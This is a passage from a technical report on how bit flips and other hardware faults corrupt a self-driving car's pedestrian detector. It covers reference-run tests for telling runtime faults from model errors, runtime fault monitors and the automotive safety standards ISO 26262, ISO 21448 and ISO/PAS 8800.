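Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, vary more widely. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns an activation of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, but 1.5 becomes NaN and 3 becomes almost zero. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped the same bit in many activations of a small image classifier. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed for some original activation values and dropped sharply for others.

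The number format limits the damage. In the 16-bit floating-point format with five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. The limit is much tighter for 8-bit integers, which many networks use to save memory and energy. The software recovers the real weight from the stored integer w as

weight = S × (w − Z),

where S is a scale and Z an offset, and all weights in a layer often share both. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, the weight 0.5 is stored as 50. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer is worth 128 steps, so flipping it gives 50 − 128 = −78, or a weight of −0.78. That is a serious error for this weight, but no flip of the stored integer can take it outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27.

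*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scale shared by a layer's weights is a weak point. It is usually a floating-point number, so a flipped exponent bit can multiply every weight in the layer by an enormous factor. This is unlikely to happen by chance. In a layer with 590,000 8-bit weights, an 8-bit offset and a 32-bit scale, only 40 of about 4.7 million bits belong to the scale and offset, so a random flip hits one of them about once in 118,000 cases.

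### From a wrong number to a wrong box

Suppose the corrupted weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ belongs to an early convolution layer of the example car's detector. A convolution moves a small filter, often 3 × 3 positions, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the products, and these sums form a feature map. Since the filter uses the same weights at every position, one corrupted weight can corrupt the whole map.

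A corrupted activation affects fewer values at first. A 3 × 3 filter covers it at only nine positions, but a layer usually has many filters, and the error appears in the feature map of each. The next convolution spreads the error to 5 × 5 positions, and the one after that to 7 × 7. After ten such layers, it can affect 21 × 21 positions, which may be much of the map if the network has also reduced the map's size.

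Normalisation usually comes next, shifting and rescaling the values to keep them in a convenient range. During driving, the most common form, batch normalisation, uses factors fixed in training, so it only multiplies an error by a constant instead of removing it, as *An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers* (2024) shows. In some other networks, which calculate the factors from the current data, one enormous value increases the measured spread so much that normalisation shrinks all the correct values towards zero.

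The values then pass through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the correct value is 2 and a fault subtracts 1,000, ReLU outputs 0 and the error is only 2. If the fault adds 1,000, ReLU outputs 1,002 and the whole error remains. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) counts ReLU as a protection against radiation faults, whereas Bacellar and colleagues rank it last among the functions they compare. Both views are reasonable, because ReLU stops many errors but not large positive ones. A function with an upper limit would also restrict those.

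Smaller errors may shrink or grow as they pass through the network. An error that shrinks by 20% at each layer is about 1% of its original size after 20 layers, while one that grows by 20% at each layer is about 38 times its original size.

The last layers of a YOLO network convert each raw confidence score to a value between 0 and 1. An absurd raw score of one million therefore becomes a confidence of 1, as in an ordinary, very confident detection.

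The final filtering discards boxes with low confidence. Where several boxes of the same class overlap strongly, it keeps only the most confident. A corrupted value can produce three kinds of error here:

- **A missed pedestrian.** The fault may push the confidence of the correct box below the threshold. It may also create a false box with a confidence of 0.99 that overlaps the correct one at 0.60, so that the filter deletes the correct box.
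- **A false pedestrian.** Boxes with high confidence pass the threshold. If they lie in different parts of the image, they do not overlap and all of them remain.
- **A displaced box.** The fault changes the position or size but not the confidence. If the lower edge is too high, the car may overestimate the pedestrian's distance, as with the tilted camera described earlier.

The mix of false and missing boxes depends on the detector. In the single-bit tests by Qutub and colleagues, 0.4% to 1.8% of flips in activations silently changed the detections in an image. In YOLOv3, tested on everyday photographs, these harmful flips added 333 false boxes on average, removed 42% of the correct ones and raised the average confidence from 0.52 to 0.99. In Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, they added almost no false boxes on street scenes but removed a third of the correct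 ones. Boxes with only a wrong position or only a wrong class were rare in all the networks.

For emergency braking, the errors of Faster R-CNN may be harder to notice, because a list that is missing one pedestrian looks like a normal result, unlike a list with 333 extra objects.

### How long a wrong value remains

A transient fault in an activation normally affects only one frame. Its effect may last longer if the network carries information from one frame to the next, or if the tracker stores a false object.

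A flipped bit in a weight, by contrast, remains until the software reloads the weight. If the software loads the weights only when the car starts, a flip at the beginning of a one-hour trip affects 72,000 frames at 20 frames per second.

In the tests by Qutub and colleagues, weight flips were also about twice as likely as activation flips to silently change the detections, and did so in 1.5% to 4.2% of cases.

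Reloading the weights from an intact copy corrects a flipped bit but not a stuck one, since the damaged cell returns to the wrong value. Qutub and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on video with bits stuck at 1 and looked for false detections that persisted in at least 10 of 15 successive frames, or about half a second. When the stuck bit was the highest exponent bit of a weight, this happened in 96% of cases, and the false boxes covered more than 81% of the image on average. Over all 32 bit positions, the probability was 3%, and the highest exponent bit accounts for nearly all of it, since one bit in 32 is also about 3%.

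A permanent fault in the processor can corrupt the new activations computed for each frame, because every frame passes through the same damaged circuit. This can happen even when all the weights in memory are correct.

### How faults in a GPU corrupt data

Most of the results above come from software that flips one bit at a time. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, examined faults in the circuit itself. They simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, using the design of a production GPU but only two of its processing blocks.

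The researchers set one point in the circuit permanently to 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small test programs, which added and multiplied numbers or matrices in several integer and floating-point formats. They then compared the output in memory with that of a fault-free reference run on the same input. Repeating this for many faults took more than three million hours of simulator time.

About 25,000 combinations of fault and program ended in silent data corruption, and 28,000 ended in a hang or an error that the hardware detected. The silent cases contained 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per case.

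| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| All bits set to zero | 50.68% |
| Other changed bits that still give a valid number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

The zeros came mainly from faults in the control logic, which distributes work across the chip. Such a fault can stop a calculation from running, so the output memory keeps its initial zeros. A car's computer may reuse memory that still contains results from the previous frame. The same fault could then leave those old values in place, which would be harder to recognise than zeros.

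Fewer than 40% of the valid but wrong numbers differed from the correct value in just one bit. The lower fraction bits changed most often and the exponent bits least, because the exponent circuits are simpler. This also explains why few of the corrupted values were NaN or infinity, which require every exponent bit to be 1. A check for these two results would miss almost all the corrupted values.

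The errors also formed patterns. A GPU of this kind runs its work in groups of 32 parallel threads that share parts of the circuit, and wrong values often recurred at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth memory address. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the gate-level study, describe similar patterns in an Nvidia H100. One fault in a matrix unit corrupted 3 × 3 patches of values, and another in a cache corrupted an entire row.

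The percentages count wrong values rather than faults, so a control fault that corrupts half of a block's output contributes far more to them than an arithmetic fault that changes a few numbers. The study covers only permanent faults, and its programs did not include an object detector. The results also depend on the chip. Tung and colleagues cite data from Alibaba in which 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors in ordinary processors involved a single bit. The neural processor in a car might resemble either those processors or the chip in the study.

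### Limits of single-bit tests

A test that flips one random bit in one number represents a particle strike on an unprotected memory cell fairly well, but not a fault in the control logic, which may erase thousands of results at once. Such a test is even less realistic for error-correcting memory, which typically repairs single flips but not those that affect several bits. Zhao and colleagues therefore flip two bits at a time.

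Testing a detector only with single-bit flips can underestimate how often faults cause critical errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3: a single flipped bit, a random value in one result, and random values or zeros in a whole group of 32 threads. A mixture of the four caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single-bit flips with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times as many with 16-bit numbers. The share of critical errors from the mixture was close to the share in neutron-beam tests.

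The same correction factor may not apply to permanent faults. A uniformly random flip hits an exponent bit in 8 of 32 cases, while the gate-level faults changed exponent bits less often than fraction bits. Single-bit tests may therefore produce too many enormous values and too few zeros and clusters of errors. In the tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, zeros did comparatively little harm to YOLOv3, while random values across a whole thread group did the most. Without tests of the actual detector, it is unclear which effect is larger.

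The single-bit method remains common because it is simple, repeatable and independent of the chip. Bires and colleagues use it to compare ways of selecting test cases, and say they do not assess how realistic it is. It also helps engineers find a network's most sensitive layers. But they need error patterns from the specific chip to estimate how often a processor fault would make the example car miss a pedestrian. Tung and colleagues propose choosing the faulty hardware unit first, then using measured distributions to draw the type of error, the number and position of wrong bits, and the spacing of wrong values.

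## Telling a runtime fault from a model error

When the example car misses a pedestrian, the cause is rarely clear from the output alone, because a corrupted weight and a gap in the training data can both produce the same empty list of bounding boxes. The most direct way to separate the two causes is a reference run, a fault-free execution of the same model on the same input. If the intact model also misses the pedestrian, the miss is normally a model error. If it detects the pedestrian, a runtime fault in the car caused the miss.

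### The reference-run test

The test has four steps:

1. Record the input image, the output and its time, the exact versions of the network and the surrounding software, and the state of the machine. This state includes the chip's temperature and clock speed, its count of memory errors and the weights in its memory.
2. Run the same model on the recorded input again, on hardware known to be sound.
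3. Compare the two outputs with each other.
4. Compare both outputs with the truth, usually boxes that people have drawn around the pedestrians in the image.

Recording is often the hardest step. Full high-definition colour frames at 20 per second take up about 124 MB per second, or nearly 450 GB per hour. A car can instead keep the last ten seconds (1.2 GB) in a buffer and save them only after hard braking or an alarm. Engineers must also read the weights out of memory before anyone restarts the computer, because a restart loads a fresh copy and destroys the evidence. A checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, can show that they have changed but not which bit flipped.

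If the car saves the image just before the network, any damage from the image signal processor goes into both runs. Both miss the pedestrian, and the camera fault looks like a model error. If the car saves the raw image instead, engineers can also repeat the image processing on a fault-free chip. Tracker faults require a longer recording, because rerunning a single frame does not reproduce a position that became NaN two seconds earlier.

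Laboratory tests are simpler because the engineer chooses the fault. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes a tool that saves the ground-truth bounding boxes, settings, results and exact faults of each run so that engineers can repeat it. *TensorFI* (2020), which presents a similar tool, assumes that the inputs are correct and that the model's parameters contain no faults. If the stored model were already corrupted, the reference run without injected faults would contain the same corruption, so comparing the two runs would not reveal it.

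### The four possible results

The table uses "suspect run" for the original run in the car.

| Suspect run | Reference run | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error, although a harmless fault may have occurred |
| Wrong | Right | Runtime error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model error, possibly with a fault as well |
| Right | Wrong | A fault happened to correct a model error |

The last case does occur. Suppose the intact network gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.50. A corrupted weight raises the confidence to 0.55, and the car brakes correctly. Qutub and colleagues observed that some of the extra boxes caused by bit flips matched real objects that the intact network had missed. They still count such a result as silent data corruption, which is sensible because the same weight may make the network detect a nonexistent pedestrian in the next frame.

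If both runs are wrong, comparing their outputs in detail can show whether a runtime error occurred as well as a model error. Identical outputs point to a model error alone. If the intact network misses one pedestrian and the suspect run misses two, the frame contains both a model error and a runtime error.

A detector also needs a definition of correct output. Qutub and colleagues match the predicted boxes to the true ones so that the total overlap in the image is as large as possible. A match counts if the class is correct and the shared area is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. They then count the false and missed objects in each image and register a corruption if either count differs from the reference run. This rule does not detect a fault that hides one pedestrian but reveals another whom the intact network missed, because both counts stay the same. Comparing the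 runs object by object would find the change.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A computer with one corrupted weight processes 10,000 frames, each showing one pedestrian, and engineers rerun all of them on fault-free hardware. A result is correct if the detector finds the pedestrian and reports nothing else.

| | Reference run right | Reference run wrong |
|---|---|---|
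| **Suspect run right** | 9,640 | 10 |
| **Suspect run wrong** | 60 | 290 |

Some outputs differ between the two runs even when both are right or both are wrong. In 200 of the 9,640 frames that both runs got right, the confidence changed slightly. In 10 of the 290 frames that both got wrong, the fault turned one wrong answer into another.

The intact model was wrong in 10 + 290 = 300 frames, so the model error rate is 3.0%. The fault turned a right answer into a wrong one in 60 frames, which gives a runtime error rate of 0.6%. Counting the 10 frames in which the fault altered an already wrong answer would raise that rate to 0.7%.

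Comparing the suspect run only with the truth gives 60 + 290 = 350 errors, or 3.5%. This figure combines errors from both causes, and retraining would not reliably remove the 60 that come from the fault. Subtracting the model error rate does not isolate the fault's effect either. It leaves only 0.5%, because the 10 accidental corrections cancel 10 of the 60 harmful changes. If the fault had corrected 60 frames instead of 10, the suspect and reference runs would have had the same error rate, and comparing their totals would not have revealed the fault.

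An engineer who compares the suspect run only with the reference run finds 200 + 10 + 60 + 10 = 280 changed outputs, or 2.8%. This percentage is more than four times the runtime error rate, because most of the changes are harmless.

Using the same frames in both runs also matters. If engineers instead compared this car with a sound car that had filmed 10,000 other frames, they would see error rates of 3.5% and 3.0%. Even if every frame were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25 percentage points, so a 0.5-point difference would be barely convincing. The paired comparison identifies each of the 60 frames.

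Qutub and colleagues show how misleading an overall score can be. Bit flips in the activations of Faster R-CNN changed its average precision on street scenes by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of the images lost a third of their correct detections on average. With YOLOv3, a single weight fault could reduce average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%. In one example with this detector, only 3.2% of 1,000 images had corrupted results, but a few images with hundreds of confident false boxes sharply lowered the overall score.

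The computer in the invented example had a lasting fault, which is rare. A detector that errs in 3% of frames makes 2,160 model errors per hour, whereas radiation, at the rate given earlier, causes one error per chip every three to four years. So without other evidence, a single missed pedestrian is far more likely to come from a model error than from a bit flip. Late frames and software faults may be much more common than bit flips, but no good public figures exist for them.

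### Disputed and difficult cases

The test makes a dirty lens look like a model error, because the dirt is part of the recorded image and the reference run reproduces the miss. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) classifies it in roughly the same way, listing dust, dirt and smashed insects on the lens as disturbances that reveal a network's lack of robustness. It puts data packets lost between the sensor and the network in the same group.

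More recent work tends to classify problems by origin. Possenti and colleagues count damage to the lens as a hardware fault and interference from outside the sensor as an environmental problem. By this logic, mud on a lens and a crack in it belong to different groups even if they hide the same pedestrian.

A single miss can also have both kinds of cause. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800, in which a triggering condition activates either a fault or a functional insufficiency, causing an error. Which of the two applies depends on what the specification requires of the network. If the network must work with up to 5% of the lens covered but misses a clearly visible pedestrian at 3%, it is insufficient. If mud covers 40%, the camera no longer delivers valid input, and the car should have recognised the blockage. Engineers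 can test this by adding the same dirt pattern to clean images of similar scenes.

Researchers have also classified slow computation in different ways. Sämann and colleagues counted excessive computation time among a network's own errors, alongside missed and false detections, and named lack of efficiency as an underlying weakness. Later work also treats lateness as a disturbance of the running system. For instance, Yuan and Kurdahi counted a camera frame as dropped if it arrived too late for the perception model.

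A reference run can separate a runtime error from a design limit if engineers compare processing times as well as bounding boxes. If the network needs 60 ms per frame on a fault-free, otherwise idle chip, it can never keep up with a new frame every 50 ms, and every car of that type has the same design limit. If it normally needs 40 ms but took 120 ms because the chip was overheating, the late result is a runtime error. The boxes may be identical in the original and reference runs, so comparing only the boxes would miss the problem.

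The reference run must use the compressed model deployed on the vehicle's chip, or accuracy lost through compression will look like a hardware fault. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that engineers develop with one software library and deploy with a lighter one, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision and may reduce the detector's performance. If the detection threshold is 0.5, and the original network gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.52 but the compressed one gives 0.49, the car misses the pedestrian although nothing is broken.

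Running the original model as a third comparison is still useful. Compression normally causes a small loss of accuracy spread over many images, but a sharp loss in one class of object may mean that the conversion software contains a mistake, such as a wrong scale for one layer. Every car with that version would have the same defect, and a reference run with the compressed model would reproduce it. Paterson and colleagues recommend repeating the verification tests on the deployment hardware, which would probably reveal such a mistake before sale.

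**Small numerical differences** can appear between two fault-free computers, or between two runs on the same one. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A parallel processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The effect is usually tiny, but it can move a detection's confidence from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999, which removes its box if the threshold is 0.5.

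Engineers can measure this natural variation by running the model many times on fault-free hardware, and then treat only larger differences as suspicious. But a tolerance that is too wide hides small corruptions. Where the software allows it, a fixed order of calculation is better because any difference between identical chips then indicates a fault. Integer sums do not depend on the order as long as they stay within range, so this problem is smaller in 8-bit networks.

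A fault that ended before the rerun is easy to misjudge if the car saved only the video, because the model detects the pedestrian in the rerun and there is no earlier output to compare. The engineer then knows only that the car did not brake, which a fault in the tracker or the brakes could also have caused. If the car saved its original output, comparing it with the reference run still shows that something went wrong.

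Even with a complete recording, the reference run shows that a fault occurred but not where. Repeating the calculation under different conditions narrows down the location.

| Rerun that removes the error | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Same computer, nothing changed | Transient fault |
| Same computer, after reloading the weights | Flipped bit in a weight |
| Another computer, same model and network input | Permanent fault in the first computer |
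| Another computer, starting from the raw image | Fault in the image processing |
| None of these | Model error, or damage already present in the raw image |

The first row is the least reliable because an intermittent fault may also disappear if the chip is cooler during the rerun, so the recording should include the temperature and clock speed.

### Identifying the cause while driving

A moving car has no correct labels to check its output against. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, therefore list indirect checks, such as comparing the output with another sensor, testing whether it is physically plausible and consistent over time, and monitoring the network's internal behaviour. They acknowledge that hardware faults can affect predictions but leave them to the established methods of ISO 26262. This is a reasonable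 division of work between teams, but an abnormal internal value may come from either a damaged chip or a damaged image. Other researchers have tested single monitors on both kinds of damage.

*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) presents the clearest attempt to identify the cause of an error. Its monitor distinguishes causes by how they change the activations. A flipped bit in memory typically makes a few values extremely large, while noise or blur in the image shifts many values slightly.

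Suppose a layer produces 256 feature maps. The monitor adds up the values in each map and sorts the 256 sums by size. It keeps only 11 as markers: the smallest, the largest and nine spaced at every 10% of the sorted order between them. If a corrupted weight affects one map, the largest marker jumps while the middle one hardly moves, whereas noise across the whole image moves many markers a little.

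The monitor then compares each marker with its range on fault-free images. For a marker q and its normal maximum q_max, the score is approximately

score = ½ × [1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)].

If the normal maximum is 100, a marker of 80 scores 0.40, one of 100 scores 0.50 and one of 10³⁰ scores 1. Values below the normal minimum also score above 0.50. A decision tree, which is a series of threshold comparisons, uses the scores to label the frame as normal or as affected by a memory fault, noise, blur or low contrast. An engineer can follow the comparisons to see why the monitor assigned a label.

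Geissler and colleagues tested the monitor on three object detectors and two image classifiers. The table shows how well it separated memory faults from image problems in four of the detector tests. Precision is the share of the monitor's alarms that had the right category, and recall is the share of corrupted results that it detected and categorized correctly. The full monitor uses every marker from every convolution layer, while the reduced one uses two or three markers from two layers.

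| Detector and images | Full monitor: precision / recall | Reduced monitor: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, everyday photographs | 96.4% / 98.6% | 94.6% / 96.3% |
| YOLOv3, street scenes | 97.5% / 99.3% | 92.1% / 96.4% |
| SSD, street scenes | 97.1% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 97.7% |
| RetinaNet, street scenes | 97.3% / 98.2% | 96.6% / 97.8% |

The reduced monitor added only 0.3% to 1.6% to the detectors' computing time. It usually works best with one marker in the first half of the network and another near the end. A damaged image changes values in the early layers, but a memory fault can arise in any layer, so normal early values followed by an abnormal value near the end suggest a fault inside the network.

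Despite these impressive results, the monitor cannot identify the missed pedestrian in the dark coat as a model error, because it has no label for one. Geissler and colleagues counted a result as corrupted only if it contained more false or missed objects than the fault-free run, so an ordinary image that the intact network gets wrong counts as normal. The monitor separates damaged hardware from damaged images, but its category for image problems mixes faults with difficult conditions, since reduced contrast can represent fog in front of a working camera.

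The false alarms would be a problem on the road. The monitor wrongly applied each fault label to about 0.2% to 0.4% of the images without that fault. At 20 frames per second, this would mean 144 to 288 false labels per hour for each type of fault. Wrong noise labels were the most common, so the number for memory faults may be lower. But memory faults are so rare that almost every memory-fault label in normal driving would still be false. Precision is high in the table because faulty and fault-free results were both common in the test set.

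The memory faults in the test also favoured a monitor that looks for extreme values. All were single flipped bits in 32-bit numbers, and extra tests targeted the three highest exponent bits, which produce the largest values. *DeepDyve* (2020) reports that when hardware faults made an 8-bit image classifier fail, its largest activation never exceeded the normal range. The monitor would probably miss such cases. Tung and colleagues simulated gate-level faults, which pose a further difficulty because single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors and some faults set results to zero.

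Later monitors cover some of the same faults but do not identify the cause. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a small circuit that checks eight values, including the brightness and contrast of the input, the largest activation in one layer and the network's confidence. They tested it on a small image classifier with 32-bit weights. Harmless bit flips raised hardly any extra alarms, while harmful ones led to alarms in 66.5% to 100% of images. A strong loss of contrast led to alarms in 76.2% of images, so an alarm rate of about 75% could come from either harmful bit flips or lost contrast.

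Knowing which of the eight values was abnormal would help identify the cause. The circuit measures brightness and contrast before the image enters the network, so a corrupted weight cannot change them. Abnormal contrast with normal activations points to the camera or the scene, while abnormal activations with normal contrast suggest a fault in the network. Sateesan and Dushku do not use the values this way, and the method would miss many image problems. Even at the strictest setting, fog caused alarms in only 15.3% of images, and most kinds of noise and blur caused them in very few.

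*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) uses a second, much smaller network to examine an image classifier's scores for all its classes. When a corrupted classifier mistakes a 5 for a 7, the scores may still follow the pattern typical of a 5. Across five classifiers, the second network detected 91% to 95% of the errors caused by single bit flips and raised false alarms on 3% to 12% of correct results. Its training data left out every image that the intact classifier gets wrong, so these figures do not show how it responds to model errors, though it may well flag many of them too.

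Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the parameters after an alarm and running the network on the same image again, as a simplified reference run inside the car. If the result changes, a corrupted parameter is the likely cause. If it stays the same, the alarm may be false, or the cause may be a model error, a damaged image or a permanent fault in the processor. The example car travels up to 0.69 m during each repeated run if the network takes the full 50 ms.

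The cause is much harder to find further down the processing chain. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven kinds of image disturbance to 1,996 recorded drives. A program trained to identify the cause from downstream signals was right about 30% of the time, no better than always naming the most common cause. They also tested SHAP, a popular method that ranks input features by their influence on a result. In one failure caused by a change in brightness, SHAP ranked brightness eighth. Investigators therefore need records from inside the perception system, because the car's path alone may not be enough to identify the fault.

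### What the pattern over time reveals

How long an error lasts is a useful clue to its cause. The table gives common patterns, but each can have more than one explanation.

| Pattern of errors | Probable cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| One frame is wrong and the next is right | Transient fault in an activation | A confidence close to the threshold |
| Errors continue in changing scenes and stop after a restart | Flipped bit in a weight | Software fault that the restart clears |
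| Errors return after every restart, in one car only | Permanent hardware fault or damaged lens | Wrong calibration or settings in that car |
| Errors follow one person and stop when that person leaves the view | Model error | Corrupted weight that affects only certain patterns |
| Many cars fail at the same place | Model error | Software overload caused by a crowded scene |

Hardware faults and model errors can both persist, so persistence alone does not prove a hardware fault. Sateesan and Dushku classify both corrupted weights and continuing sensor degradation as persistent, and note that neither has to affect every frame. A network that fails to recognise a dark coat may also miss the same pedestrian in all 40 frames of a two-second approach. Checking whether the errors continue after the scene has changed is therefore more informative.

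This also complicates methods that combine several frames. The circuit by Sateesan and Dushku raises an alarm if at least two of the last three results look abnormal. If each result has an independent probability p of looking abnormal, the probability of an alarm is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For an intact network with p = 1.03%, this is 0.03%, and for the harmful corruption that was hardest to detect, with p = 66.5%, it is 74%. But successive camera frames are not independent, since they show nearly the same scene. An unusual pedestrian who makes one result look abnormal will probably affect the next two as well, so the real false alarm rate could be far higher than the formula gives. Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that the rule needs testing on ordered sequences.

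The size and position of errors can help distinguish a runtime fault from a model error. In examples of YOLOv3 with a stuck bit, Qutub and colleagues found false boxes covering about 66% of the image, while the intact network's own false detections covered less than 1%. An ordinary model error is unlikely to explain such an output. A detected object that stays at the same place in the image while the car turns suggests a mark on the lens or a fault in the sensor, because a real object would move across the image.

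If a corrupted weight makes the detector return an empty list in every frame, the output is consistent over time and matches that of an empty road, so the output alone does not reveal the fault. The car then needs another source of information, such as a radar echo from the pedestrian or a test image with a known result. The radar can show that the camera system missed something, but only a reference run can show whether the model or a fault was responsible.

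## What automotive standards require

Which standard governs a runtime error depends on the error's cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to components that contain a trained model. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

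None of the three is a law, but product law typically expects manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*). ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 and provides only the contents list, introduction and scope for free, so most public information about its individual clauses comes from engineers' papers, slides and guides.

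### How the three documents divide the work

ISO 26262 covers both random hardware faults and systematic faults in sensors. Possenti and colleagues classify a light detector's loss of sensitivity as a random hardware fault, and crashed firmware, data packets in the wrong order and a failed image signal processor as systematic faults.

ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers. When ISO (2022) turned ISO 21448 from a specification into a full standard, it expanded the scope to include all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after the function goes into use.

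ISO/PAS 8800 is somewhat broader than ISO 21448, which concerns functions that rely on interpreting their surroundings. In ISO's example, an engine controller uses AI to improve performance, and only ISO/PAS 8800 covers its AI-specific weaknesses. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when AI serves as a safety mechanism, a technical measure that detects a fault or limits its effect during operation. The document therefore covers a second neural network that monitors a pedestrian detector.

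According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model in an AI system, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional pre-processing and post-processing software in the same system. Nolte and colleagues quote the definition of an AI model, which produces its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Trained networks meet this definition, unlike hand-written rules.

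The table applies the division to the example car.

| Part | Problem | Governing document |
|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | Cells lose sensitivity with age | ISO 26262 |
| Camera in working order | Fog hides the pedestrian | ISO 21448 |
| Resizing software | Programming mistake | ISO 26262 |
| Neural network | Too few dark coats in the training data | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Memory that holds the weights | Flipped bit | ISO 26262 |
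| Filter for overlapping boxes | Programming mistake | ISO 26262 |
| Filter for overlapping boxes | Specified threshold merges two people who stand close together | ISO 21448 |

The last two rows concern the same few lines of code. The document that applies depends on the cause of the problem as well as on the part.

Some causes fit both standards. Possenti and colleagues describe a cracked lens that lets moisture in, so that a hardware fault and the weather together blur the image. They also note that a calibration error caused by ageing may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis. If the hardware and perception teams each assume that the other has dealt with such a cause, it will go unaddressed. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes BMW's approach, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) warn of such gaps in responsibility and of duplicated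 work where the standards overlap.

### What ISO 26262 requires for malfunctions

Engineers first list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause. They rate each one for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the relevant driving situation occurs, E1 to E4 here) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) reproduce the table that turns the ratings into an ASIL in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Adding the three numbers gives the same result, provided that none of them is zero:

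| Sum of S, E and C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that normal development quality is enough, without special safety requirements from ISO 26262.

Suppose that in the example car, missing a pedestrian and making an emergency stop for a nonexistent one both rate S3 and E4. An attentive driver can counteract a missed pedestrian much more easily than a false stop, so the miss might rate C1, which gives ASIL B, and the false stop C3, which gives ASIL D. A flipped bit in one weight can cause either error, so the memory that stores the weights must meet ASIL D unless engineers limit the false braking by other means.

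For each hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard when there is no obstacle ahead". They derive detailed system, hardware and software requirements from this goal, and these requirements inherit its ASIL.

ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for hardware failures but no failure rates for software, according to *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025). For software, it prescribes development and testing methods, such as coding guidelines, automated code analysis and fault injection, which become more demanding as the ASIL rises. The assumption is that careful work keeps the number of mistakes acceptably low.

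This assumption suits the camera driver or the task scheduler better than a trained network. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines which of the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 still work for machine learning, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers cannot fully specify the task, for instance because no complete definition of "pedestrian" exists, only about half of the verification and testing methods apply. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the network's internal workings, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspecting the code. ISO/PAS 8800 is partly a response to this problem.

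ISO 26262 lists typical failure modes for sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* names four: a signal outside its valid range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at a valid value, and oscillation. In the example car, a camera that has tipped by half a degree produces an offset, and a frozen image is a signal stuck at a valid value. The safety mechanisms for these failure modes compare redundant inputs, compare different sensors, or check whether a value is plausible.

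### Hardware targets by ASIL

ISO 26262 measures hardware failure rates in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Part 5 of the standard, on hardware, classifies faults by their effect on a safety goal:

- A **single-point fault** can violate the safety goal by itself, in a part that no safety mechanism protects.
- A **residual fault** can also violate the goal by itself. It occurs in a protected part, but the safety mechanism does not control it.
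- A **latent fault** does no harm alone, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it. It becomes dangerous when another fault occurs. For example, a broken error-correction circuit leaves the memory working but removes its protection against the next flipped bit.
- A **safe fault** does not significantly raise the probability of violating the goal.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the relevant failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. If a part has 100 FIT of dangerous faults and the coverage is 90%, the residual rate is 10 FIT.

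The standard uses three measures. The single-point fault metric shows how well the design avoids faults that are dangerous by themselves:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate.

The latent fault metric applies to the faults that remain after subtracting these:

latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate).

The total includes all safety-related hardware that engineers consider for the safety goal. The third measure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is the average hourly rate at which such failures violate the safety goal over the vehicle's operating life.

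| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Hardware failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 100 FIT |
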